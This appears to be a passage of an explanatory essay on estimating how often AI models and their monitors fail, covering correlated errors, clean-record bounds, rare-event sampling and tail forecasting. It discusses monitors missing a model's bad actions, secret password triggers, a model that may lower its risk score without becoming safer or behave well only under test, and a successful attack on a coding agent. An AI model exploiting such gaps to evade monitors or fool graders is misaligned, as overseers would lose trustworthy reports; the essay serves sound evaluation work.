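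Programs written by AI systems show the same pattern. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents and obtained 48 working programs in three programming languages. On a million random cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Programs from different agents and in different languages often failed on exactly the same cases. Many programs computed the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them.

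Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

Ignorance and hard inputs can act at the same time. If two safeguards are independent once the input and all the unknown facts are fixed, the chance that both fail has three parts:

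(average failure rate)² + variance from ignorance + variance from hard inputs

The middle term is the analyst's uncertainty about the overall failure rate, which research can reduce. The last term is how much difficulty varies from one input to the next, averaged over the possibilities she hasn't ruled out. This variation would remain even if she knew every failure rate, unless someone improved the safeguards or changed the inputs they receive.

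### Copies and monitors from one model family

Running more copies of a model means processing more inputs, which creates more chances to trigger any fault the copies share, although it does not make a shared fault more likely to exist. When a common input triggers the fault, many copies may fail in the same hour, and an operator who planned for scattered failures may be unable to cope.

Using one copy of a model to check another gives some protection, because checking is a different task and the checker may notice an error that it would have made itself. But both copies share the same training and any gaps in it, so the checker is most likely to miss the kinds of errors that the first copy makes. A different model from the same developer may also share much of that training and its gaps.

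Measurements support this, though how much a change of model helps depends on the task. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Majority voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved without error from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed, as one would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's theory. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, errors had a correlation of 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 between families, and seventeen models together were equivalent to fewer than three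 independent voters.

Choosing a checker from another family is therefore sensible but may gain little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same factual claims and counted how often both accepted a false one. If both models have the error rate p and their errors have the correlation ρ, that chance is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

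With one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. Differences in accuracy between models outweighed the benefit of variety. Nogueira and colleagues' results are similar. Their groups of five programs from a single model gained less from voting than the mixed groups did, but were right more often (0.94 versus 0.91).

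The balance changes when errors are rare, which is the case that matters most for serious misbehaviour. If a model and its monitor each err 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both err in 1 of 10,000 cases. With a correlation of 0.26, both err in about 27 of 10,000, and nearly all of that comes from the second term of the formula. This shows why low individual error rates are not enough to estimate how often both fail together. The numbers are only an illustration, because nobody knows whether correlations measured on factual claims carry over to rare and dangerous behaviour.

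Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for making AI systems safe and tentatively concluded that they share many weaknesses. One is that a developer under competitive pressure may be unwilling to use any technique that makes its product less useful. Another is that a sudden jump in AI capability could defeat several techniques that worked on weaker systems. They recommend that researchers often favour a technique that fails for different reasons from the others, even if it fails somewhat more often by itself.

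A developer who already has a monitor needs to know how often it misses the bad actions that this particular model would take. A monitor might catch 99% of the examples in a test set and still miss half of the model's bad actions if the people who wrote the examples did not anticipate what the model would do.

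## What a record without failures can show

Many tests for serious misbehaviour end without a failure. Such a result sets an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit depends on how many trials the tester ran.

Suppose a model fails on a share p of the tasks it meets in use, and a tester picks n tasks at random from the same mix. The chance that all n go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is tiny when p is large, so a clean record counts against large values of p. By convention, statisticians rule out the values that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value left satisfies

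(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the solution is

95% upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

For 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces 3.

After 1,000 clean prompts, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. If the rate were 0.3% or more, a test of this length would produce at least one failure at least 95% of the time. The limit is not an estimate of the rate, which may be zero. But the rate could also be just under 0.3%, and a service that handles a billion requests would then have almost 3 million failures. To bring that number down to three, the tester would need a billion clean prompts.

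A single failure makes the test longer. Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, calculate that a tester needs 4,602 clean runs to be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in 1,000 runs. If one run fails, she needs 6,635 runs in total, all on the unchanged program.

Tests of this size are still useful against common faults. The fault that delayed the first Space Shuttle launch had more than a 1% chance of appearing on any mission, and Littlewood and Strigini think a modest amount of realistic testing would have given high confidence that there was no such fault. About 300 runs without a failure would be enough, according to the formula.

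### The chance of another clean stretch

An upper limit does not tell an operator how likely her system is to get through the next year. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation that does. They take a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, and assume that its failures arrive at random at some constant rate λ per hour. An observer with no prior belief treats every value of λ as equally plausible. The chance of t₀ clean hours is e^(−λt₀), so the record shifts her belief towards low rates. She then averages the chance of surviving another t hours, e^(−λt), over her new beliefs:

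chance of surviving another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, she should give the program a 99% chance of surviving the next 10 hours, a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000, and a 10% chance of surviving the next 9,000. However long the record is, the chance of a failure before it doubles in length is 50%.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that nobody really finds all failure rates equally plausible. But they argue that representing ignorance differently would not make up the difference of several orders of magnitude between the reliability that tests can show and the reliability that critical systems require. Only an observer who starts with very strong grounds for trusting the program can conclude much more from the same record.

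Civil aviation usually requires critical systems to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. An observer with no prior belief would need to see a billion hours without a failure, about 114,000 years, before giving the system an even chance of surviving another billion.

Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, reached the same conclusion with classical statistics. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. To measure that rate, engineers would have to wait for at least one failure. The expected wait is more than a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. Butler and Finelli thought that budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

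They found an exception for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. The evidence depends on the number of inputs rather than the number of hours, so if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 16 days.

AI developers are closer to this exception than aircraft engineers are, because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. But being able to run many trials does not remove the difficulty. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini note that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the test setup faithfully represents real use and whether the method of detecting failures is reliable.

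### Why engineers set targets that tests cannot confirm

A target of one failure in a billion hours still leaves a noticeable chance of failure across a large fleet. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation for 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, in which the chance of at least one such failure somewhere in the fleet is about 0.1. That figure implies roughly nine hours of flying a day for each aircraft. Since an aircraft has many critical systems, it is reasonable to require that the chance for any one of them be no higher than 10%.

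The same arithmetic applies to a widely used AI model. If it handled a billion requests a day and failed seriously on one in a billion, it would still fail seriously about once a day.

A target of this kind is based on how much harm people will accept, but time and money limit testing, so there is no reason for the target to match what testing can show. The gap may even grow. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the protection system of a proposed British reactor was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a billion, whereas the limit for the Sizewell B power station twenty years earlier was one in ten million.

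When evidence falls short of a target, they see three honest options. The operator can leave the system out of service, use it with limited confidence, or accept a weaker target, at least at first. They regard accepting a weaker target as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which nobody should disguise by overstating the technical evidence.

### Four conditions behind the limit

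The 3/n limit assumes that test inputs match the operational profile, that trials are independent, that the tester recognises every failure, and that the system does not change. A record can show no failures even when any of these assumptions is false.

Suppose that 5% of real requests are in languages missing from the 1,000 test prompts. The test limits the failure rate on the other 95% to 0.3%, but the model might fail on every request in the missing languages, so the limit on the overall failure rate is about 5.3%. Including every kind of request but in the wrong proportions raises the limit less. If no kind of request is more than twice as common in use as in the test, the limit at most doubles.

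Errors in the profile matter more as claims become stronger. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an inaccuracy too small to affect a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000 could seriously undermine a claim of one in a million. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that future inputs must have the same distribution as past ones, not just a similar one. They describe software that stops its normal function when a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the old records but sometimes occurs in a new customer's data, the software will fail for that customer despite its clean history.

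Developers may also be wrong about which inputs their programs use. In another of their examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

Trials are not independent when something carries over from one to the next. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, imagine a program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th run. After 65,535 clean runs, the formula gives a limit of about 0.005%, but the next run is certain to fail. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that the runs were never independent, because each inherits the counter from the one before. The fault cannot occur if operators reset the program before every use. Otherwise, the tester has to treat the whole stretch between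 resets as one trial. Tests of an AI agent that keeps notes from one task to the next have the same problem.

If trials come in groups that succeed or fail together, n is the number of groups. Suppose a tester collects 1,000 clean replies in 20 conversations, and the replies in each conversation would be either all sound or all bad. The limit is then about 14%, instead of the 0.3% for 1,000 independent replies.

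If a grader catches only a share c of all failures, the limit rises from 3/n to 3/(cn), a correction that Littlewood and Strigini give. With 1,000 clean prompts, the limit is 0.5% for a grader who catches 60% of failures and 3% for one who catches 10%. But the tester has to know c, and the record sets no limit on the rate of any kind of failure that the grader never notices.

The count also depends on what the tester calls a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts the number of incidents under three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful outputs, the next adds failures to refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish as well. Gemma failed to refuse in 14.1% of its outputs but produced almost no gibberish, while GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.1%. Across a billion requests, counting failures to refuse could therefore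 add as many as 141 million incidents for Gemma, and counting gibberish could add as many as 61 million for GPT-OSS.

When a system changes, its old record still bounds the failure rate of the old version, but the failure-free count, n, may have to restart from zero for the new one. Littlewood and Strigini report that assessors in some safety-critical fields, including nuclear power, treat any modified program as a new one because nobody can bound the harm a new fault might do. A developer who changes a model's weights, system prompt or surrounding filters needs a further argument to apply the old evidence to the new version.

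A program's surroundings can change too. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then fail the next day. Ladkin replies that the date is an input to the program and that nobody had tested that value. He is right about the mathematics, but the example shows how hard it is to list every input a program depends on.

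### What counts as one trial

Littlewood and Strigini advise testers to choose stretches of operation long enough that successive results are independent in real use. For a spacecraft's control software, this may mean a whole mission instead of one cycle of the program. For an AI agent, their advice suggests using a whole task from a fresh start. If an agent completes 50 tasks of 200 steps each without failure, it has taken 10,000 steps, but the upper limit on its failure rate is about 6% per task, not 0.03% per step.

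Trials also have to last as long as the system will run in use. As Daniels and Tudor observe, a million copies that each run for one hour give the same total running time as one copy that runs for a million hours, but provide no assurance that any copy will work in its second hour.

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so testers often collect many outputs from a few prompts. *Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, for instance, obtained 9,000 outputs per model from 90 prompts. Whether this counts as 9,000 trials or 90 depends on how much the prompts differ from one another.

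Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula. Suppose a tester picks n prompts at random, sends each one K times and averages the results. Each prompt has its own failure rate, and the variance of the overall average is

(variance between prompts + average variance within prompts / K) / n

Sending each prompt more often reduces only the second term. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the first term data variance and the second prediction variance.

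As an illustration, let 2% of prompts make a model fail half the time, and let the rest never make it fail. The overall failure rate is 1%. The variance between prompts is 0.02 × 0.5² − 0.01² = 0.0049, and the average variance within prompts is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005. The square root of the formula gives the standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the tester's estimate:

| Test | Outputs | Standard error (percentage points) |
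|---|---|---|
| 90 prompts, once each | 90 | 1.05 |
| 90 prompts, 100 times each | 9,000 | 0.74 |
| 9,000 prompts, once each | 9,000 | 0.10 |

Generating 100 times as many outputs from the same 90 prompts removes less than a third of the error, while putting the same effort into new prompts removes 90% of it.

The effect on a clean record is worse. There is a 16% chance that none of the 90 prompts is among the troublesome 2%, and then all 9,000 outputs will be clean. A tester who counts them as 9,000 trials will put the failure rate below 0.033%, when it is 1%. The safe upper limit is 3 divided by the number of prompts, or 3.3% here, however often she repeats each one, because repetition adds nothing if some prompts always cause a failure and the others never do, which might be the case.

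Prompts can also be related to one another. Some reading tests ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. On one such test, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large when he accounted for this grouping.

Repeating a prompt does help to find failures that it causes only occasionally. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), the estimated failure probability was near zero after a few samples of each prompt, rose as samples accumulated, and then settled. The paper concludes that shallow testing systematically underestimates risk. The average over many short tests would be correct, but a single short test usually misses a rare failure. If a prompt causes a failure 1% of the time, about nine in ten testers who each try it ten times will see no failure.

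When a choice such as the scoring method introduces systematic error, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends repeating the evaluation with different choices, or else reporting how much the result depends on them.

### "Proven in use"

Industrial safety standards have used clean records in this way for years. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, lets a developer argue that existing software is "proven in use", and an annex sets out how much history she needs. Ladkin and Littlewood give these figures for software that runs continuously; the last column converts them into years for a single copy:

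| Claimed failure rate | Clean hours for 95% confidence | Clean hours for 99% confidence | Years for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 460,000 | 52 |
| Below 1 per million hours | 3 million | 4.6 million | 525 |
| Below 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million | 46 million | 5,250 |
| Below 1 per 100 million hours | 300 million | 460 million | 52,500 |

The first row, 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one per 100,000 hours, is the weakest claim that the standard recognises for such software. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, misstates it as 99% confidence that the software will run for 100,000 hours without a failure. Software with a failure rate of exactly one per 100,000 hours would have only a 37% chance of lasting that long. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a record of 460,000 hours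 without a failure gives an 82% chance of surviving another 100,000.

According to the chapter, an assessor also cannot relax the conditions a little and accept only slightly less confidence in return, because software can behave very differently after a small change in its inputs.

Developers nevertheless try to use the table without checking the conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client with about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, more than the table's third row requires. They object that one trial of an operating system lasts from switching it on to switching it off, and that the exact sequence of inputs in that time has almost certainly never occurred before and is unlikely to recur. They therefore cannot see how anyone would show that future use will match the record. In a 2013 mailing-list message titled *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, Ladkin reported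 that the German national committee considered the standard's criteria inappropriate.

Daniels and Tudor go further and reject most statistical evaluation of software, arguing that the chance of success is rarely the same on every run. They prefer the approach of the aviation software standard DO-178C, which gives no method for predicting failure rates because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Ladkin defends the mathematics and says that their examples break its conditions. But he agrees that nobody can simply look up a number in the annex and apply it, so the two sides disagree less in practice than their papers suggest.

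An AI developer who points to months of use without a serious incident is also making a proven-in-use argument, usually with weaker support. The developer may have replaced the model several times in those months, users keep finding new uses for it, and the developer may not know about some incidents.

The aviation standard does not state a number, but this leaves the uncertainty in place. Littlewood and Strigini complained that regulators in effect required a very low failure probability, then certified the software by some other, insufficient method because nobody could prove that it met the requirement. They described a different approach in the British nuclear industry, whose guidelines told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower risk had to use separate safety systems to achieve it.

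## Estimating failure rates too small to observe directly

A tester who sees no failures needs about three million trials to conclude that a failure rate is below one in a million. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each trial. These methods reduce uncertainty about the failure rate, but each relies on assumptions about things like the mix of inputs or the grader's judgement. Running more trials does not reduce uncertainty about those assumptions.

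Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave the first formal statement of the problem for language models, which is to estimate how likely a model's output is to have a certain property when the input is drawn at random from a precisely specified distribution. They ran their models without random word choice, so only the inputs were random. They studied single tokens (words or pieces of words) that three very small models produced on between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. To learn the true probabilities, they ran the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each type. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 model runs, which is usually too few for plain sampling to find such an output even once.

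### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling draws from a different mix of inputs, in which failures are more common, and then corrects for the change. Let p(x) be the probability of an input x in real use and q(x) its probability in the new mix. From n draws,

estimated failure rate = (sum of p(x)/q(x) over the failures observed) / n

Suppose one input in 10,000 makes a model fail, and a tester finds a mix in which half of the inputs do. If the failing inputs keep their relative frequencies, each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. She sees about 250 failures in 500 draws, so her estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, the true rate. With 500 ordinary draws, she would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

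The hard part is finding such a mix. Wu and Hilton found one by calculating how much each possible change to an input would raise the model's score for the target token. One version of their method adjusts each input position separately and worked better on the smaller models. The other changes whole inputs step by step, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination, and it worked better on the larger models.

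Either way, the tester learns the failure rate for the mix she specified if her search can find the failing inputs, but it may not be able to. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that it is practically impossible to find an input that produces a chosen output. The probability of that output is still easy to estimate by treating the function's results as random.

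### Estimating without finding a failure

That example suggests estimating a failure rate from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. Wu and Hilton's method records the activations just before the model's last step for a random sample of inputs. It splits each set of activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real cases into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these artificial cases that would produce the target token.

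With this method, the tester no longer has to find a failing input, but she has to assume the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. In the experiments, the method did better than plain sampling and worse than importance sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate the probability of failure in stages instead. Their program starts with a population of activations and scores each by how close the target token is to being the model's top-ranked token. It discards activations that score below a threshold, copies the rest, and randomly varies the copies while keeping their scores at or above that threshold. Then it raises the threshold and repeats. The estimate is the product of the shares that survive each stage, so nine stages with 10% survival each give an estimate of one in a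 billion.

The random variation follows a distribution that Parulekar and Liu fitted to ordinary activations. If the distribution fits poorly far from the ordinary cases, the estimate is also poor. Some of the activations this variation produces may not correspond to any text a user could type.

Comparing methods also requires deciding how heavily to penalize each kind of error. Wu and Hilton's measure becomes infinite when a method returns an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu's measure stays finite at zero and has a setting for how much more heavily to penalize an underestimate than an equally large overestimate.

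Which method did best depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized relative to overestimates. When the two were penalized about equally, the staged method did better than every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the pairing method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, the pairing method did best because it tends to estimate too high. Searches for failing inputs often found none for the rarest tokens and so gave an estimate of zero, which is the most dangerous mistake for a safety claim.

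These rankings come from models far smaller than any in commercial use. Even the "true" values are uncertain for the rarest events, since an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certification that a model is safe.

### Rare answers to one request

When a model chooses its words with some randomness, it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models without using tricks to get around their safeguards. With the randomness turned off, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly drawn answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

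*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a given behaviour. Angell and colleagues estimate this probability by importance sampling over the model's answers instead of its inputs. They make an unsafe version of the model by weakening an activation pattern associated with refusal. A judge model grades the unsafe version's answers, and the researchers weight each harmful answer by the ratio of the original model's probability of writing it to the unsafe version's.

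With 500 answers, the method could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, and it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. The evidence is weaker for the rarest behaviour because the reference values came from 10,000 ordinary answers per request. In a sample of that size, an event with a probability of one in 10,000 appears once on average and not at all 37% of the time. The comparison also excluded requests with no observed failure.

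Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested their method on events as rare as one in a billion, whose probabilities they could check independently. They create the unsafe version by training the model's weights to make the event more likely. In their most easily checked tests, for events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. The larger of their two models was still small, at 2.6 billion weights.

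They also explain how importance sampling can underestimate a failure rate. Suppose a model answers a certain prompt with blunt harmful advice once in 10,000 times and with subtle harmful advice nine times in 10,000. A tester samples instead from an unsafe version of the model, which gives the blunt advice half the time but the subtle advice only once in a million. If she draws 500 answers, she will almost certainly see about 250 blunt failures and no subtle ones. After reweighting these results to match the original model, she will estimate its failure rate at about 0.01%, when it is 0.1%.

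Her method is still statistically unbiased, because the average over many testers is correct. About one tester in 2,000 would see a subtle failure, give it a weight of 900, and arrive at an impossible failure rate of about 180%. All the others would get similar, steady, wrong answers. Yang and colleagues warn that a tester cannot use the weights she observes to certify that she has covered the failures she has not observed.

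*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use the unsafe version. The program starts many answers with the original model and gives each an equal share of the probability. At intervals, it groups the unfinished answers by how likely they look to end in failure, and gives each group about the same number of continuations. If 2 of 100 unfinished answers look dangerous, the program replaces them with 50 copies that share their 2% of the probability, and thins the other 98 to 50 that share the remaining 98%. The estimated failure rate is the total probability assigned to the finished answers that fail.

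This estimate is unbiased however the program sorts the answers, even if an assessor later changes the definition of a failure and regrades the same answers. By contrast, an unsafe version built around the old definition might rarely produce the newly defined failures. Bad sorting still makes the estimate less precise, because an answer that looks harmless at first but ends in failure gets no extra continuations.

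Most of these methods need access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a staged method that works without it. In four checks on overlong or repetitive answers, the method's average over five runs fell within the 95% range from direct sampling.

The elicitation probability of one prompt is little help in predicting that of another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 requests in 25 ways, without trying to make them more effective. The rewording often changed the estimated probability of harm by several powers of ten. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. So even with a perfect estimate for every test prompt, a developer would not know how the model will respond to the prompts that users actually send.

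### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tackle that second problem. From a small set of m evaluation queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among a much larger number n of deployment queries. They begin by measuring the elicitation probability p of each evaluation query and converting it to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

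The score rises with p and puts probabilities that differ by many powers of ten on a convenient scale. They then take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. In a set of 1,000 queries, the highest score stands for about one query in 1,000 and the tenth highest for about one in 100. Next, they fit a straight line to these ten points:

ln(share of queries with a higher score) = a × score + b

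To forecast for n queries, they set the share to 1/n, solve for the score, and convert it back to a probability.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random quantities. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the line is approximately straight at the high end. They support this choice with their results and with an analogy to how regularly language models improve with more training.

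Suppose, as an illustration, that the line through the ten points rises by 0.25 for every tenfold increase in rarity:

| Rarity of the query | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.50 | 0.0005% | Evaluation |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.25 | 0.008% | Evaluation |
| 1 in 10,000 | −2.00 | 0.06% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.75 | 0.3% | Forecast |

Every evaluation query has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the behaviour, but the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries is 3 in 1,000.

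For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries seeking dangerous chemical or biological information on each of 19 topics. For four Claude models, they used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the evaluation scores rather than fitting a line to the ten highest.

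The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Its average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), compared with about 250 (2.4 powers of ten) for the baseline. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases and the baseline in 72%, which matters because an underestimate makes a system seem safer than it is. Larger evaluation sets reduced the error. For 10,000 deployment queries, the average error fell from 2.15 powers of ten with 100 evaluation queries to 1.29 with 1,000.

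If the 72% success rate and the average error of 1.7 powers of ten cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed must have been wrong by more than three powers of ten on average. Someone who relies on a single forecast should therefore allow for an occasional very large error.

In most of these tests, the behaviour was producing one exact sentence, and a computer can calculate the probability of that sentence without generating any answers. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer that contained a key term, with an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the queries were instructions that set up the model as an assistant for some job. But a model's choice between two options may not match what it would do as an agent.

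### When the tail has a second part

The straight line reduces a developer's ignorance only about the riskiest queries of the kinds she has sampled. For example, if one real query in 20,000 has an odd feature that makes the model fail 90% of the time, there is a 95% chance that a set of 1,000 evaluation queries, like the one in the table, contains no such query. In that case, the ten highest scores lie on the same line as before, and the forecast for 100,000 queries is still 0.3%.

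The real 100,000 queries will include about five with the feature. The highest elicitation probability among the 100,000 will almost certainly be 90%, and the developer should expect four or five failures from the queries with the feature alone. Checking how well the line fits will not reveal this, because none of the ten points comes from a query with the feature. If a kind of query is missing from her sample, she can conclude only that its share of real queries is at most 3 divided by the number of evaluation queries. Here that limit is 0.3%, so as many as 300 of the 100,000 could have the feature.

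*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the forecast's error into three parts. The first is noise from using so few points. With ten points, this noise makes the forecast too high on average, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only a third of the time. The second comes from curvature. The forecast is too low if the highest scores rise faster than a straight line and too high if they level off. The third arises when the evaluation set happens to lack a rare, risky kind of input, which always lowers the forecast.

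They tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion weights. Jones and colleagues had generated all their queries on each topic with one model and one instruction, so those queries were probably more alike than real prompts are. The forecast may work best on narrow, uniform sets of queries, which least resemble general use.

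A related assumption is that deployment queries come from the same distribution as evaluation queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, and they note that attackers may adapt. In Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments with a model guarding a password, the forecast's squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8 when the evaluation set contained only the mildest type of attack.

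Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a mix of inputs broad enough to give some probability to any input the model could receive in use. This might expose a model that behaves well only when tested, but the result would no longer be a failure rate for real use. To convert it into one, a developer would have to know how much more common the dangerous inputs are in practice than in the mix.

Grading errors matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, and that the grader catches every harmful answer but also flags one harmless answer in 1,000. The estimated failure rate will be about 11 in 10,000, eleven times the true rate. A grader that misses failures makes the estimate too low, just as it can make a record look clean when failures occurred. Importance sampling corrects neither error, and only gives a more precise estimate of how often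 the grader would flag an answer. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm in ways that its judge does not detect.

Failures set off by a secret trigger, such as a password, are difficult to estimate with any of these methods. A search that relies on small improvements gets no guidance if an almost correct password has no effect. Extrapolating from activations avoids the search, but activations from ordinary inputs may contain no sign of the trigger if it switches on an otherwise inactive part of the model.

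Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast, by training it until its highest risk scores follow a straight line. In the password experiments, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. They warn that a model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer. Their score was based on only the first token of a reply, for example, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later. They checked for this in one version of the experiment by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a larger model before and after training. The original model revealed the password in 388 of them, and the retrained one in none.

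## When more test runs help and when they do not

A test's estimate of how often a model succeeds at a dangerous task can be wrong because of luck in the runs or because of systematic error, and more runs reduce only the part due to luck. For n independent runs, the two combine as follows:

expected squared error = variance of one run / n + (systematic error)²

There is no third term, because luck averages out to zero and so neither cancels nor reinforces the systematic error over many tests.

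Suppose a model succeeds on 30% of runs when a tester sets up the task in her usual way, but would succeed on 45% if she drew out its best performance. The variance of one run is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the standard error is 4.6 percentage points with 100 runs and 0.46 with 10,000. More runs don't reduce the 15-point shortfall from weak elicitation. Taking the square root of the sum of the two squared errors gives a typical total error of 15.7 points with 100 runs and 15.0 with 10,000, so a hundredfold increase in testing barely reduces the error. It also makes the result more misleading, because the tester can now report a 95% range of 29% to 31%, which looks precise but is far from 45%.

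Dividing the variance of one run by the square of the systematic error gives the number of runs at which both parts matter equally. Beyond that number, the systematic error is the larger part:

| Systematic error | Runs at which luck matters equally |
|---|---|
| 15 points | 9 |
| 5 points | 84 |
| 2 points | 525 |
| 1 point | 2,100 |

### Errors that every run repeats

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Its score depends on its instructions, how long it may work, and its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work in steps. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that on some agent tasks these choices changed results much more than switching between versions of a model did. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models more compute and let them resubmit answers. It used only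 one scaffold, so it presents its results as a conservative lower bound.

Testers who look for weaknesses in a system's defences can make the same mistake. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test in which 72 attack scenarios, each run ten times against an AI coding agent, never succeeded. One researcher's targeted attack then succeeded roughly 60–80% of the time in a small sample. By the 3/n rule, 720 runs without a success put the attack success rate below about 0.4%, or below about 4% if each scenario counts as only one run, but neither limit applies to attacks unlike those 72.

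A tester can find out how large the shortfall is by asking several teams to get the best score they can from the same model, or by repeatedly giving the model more time and computing power. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, she hasn't found the model's limit.

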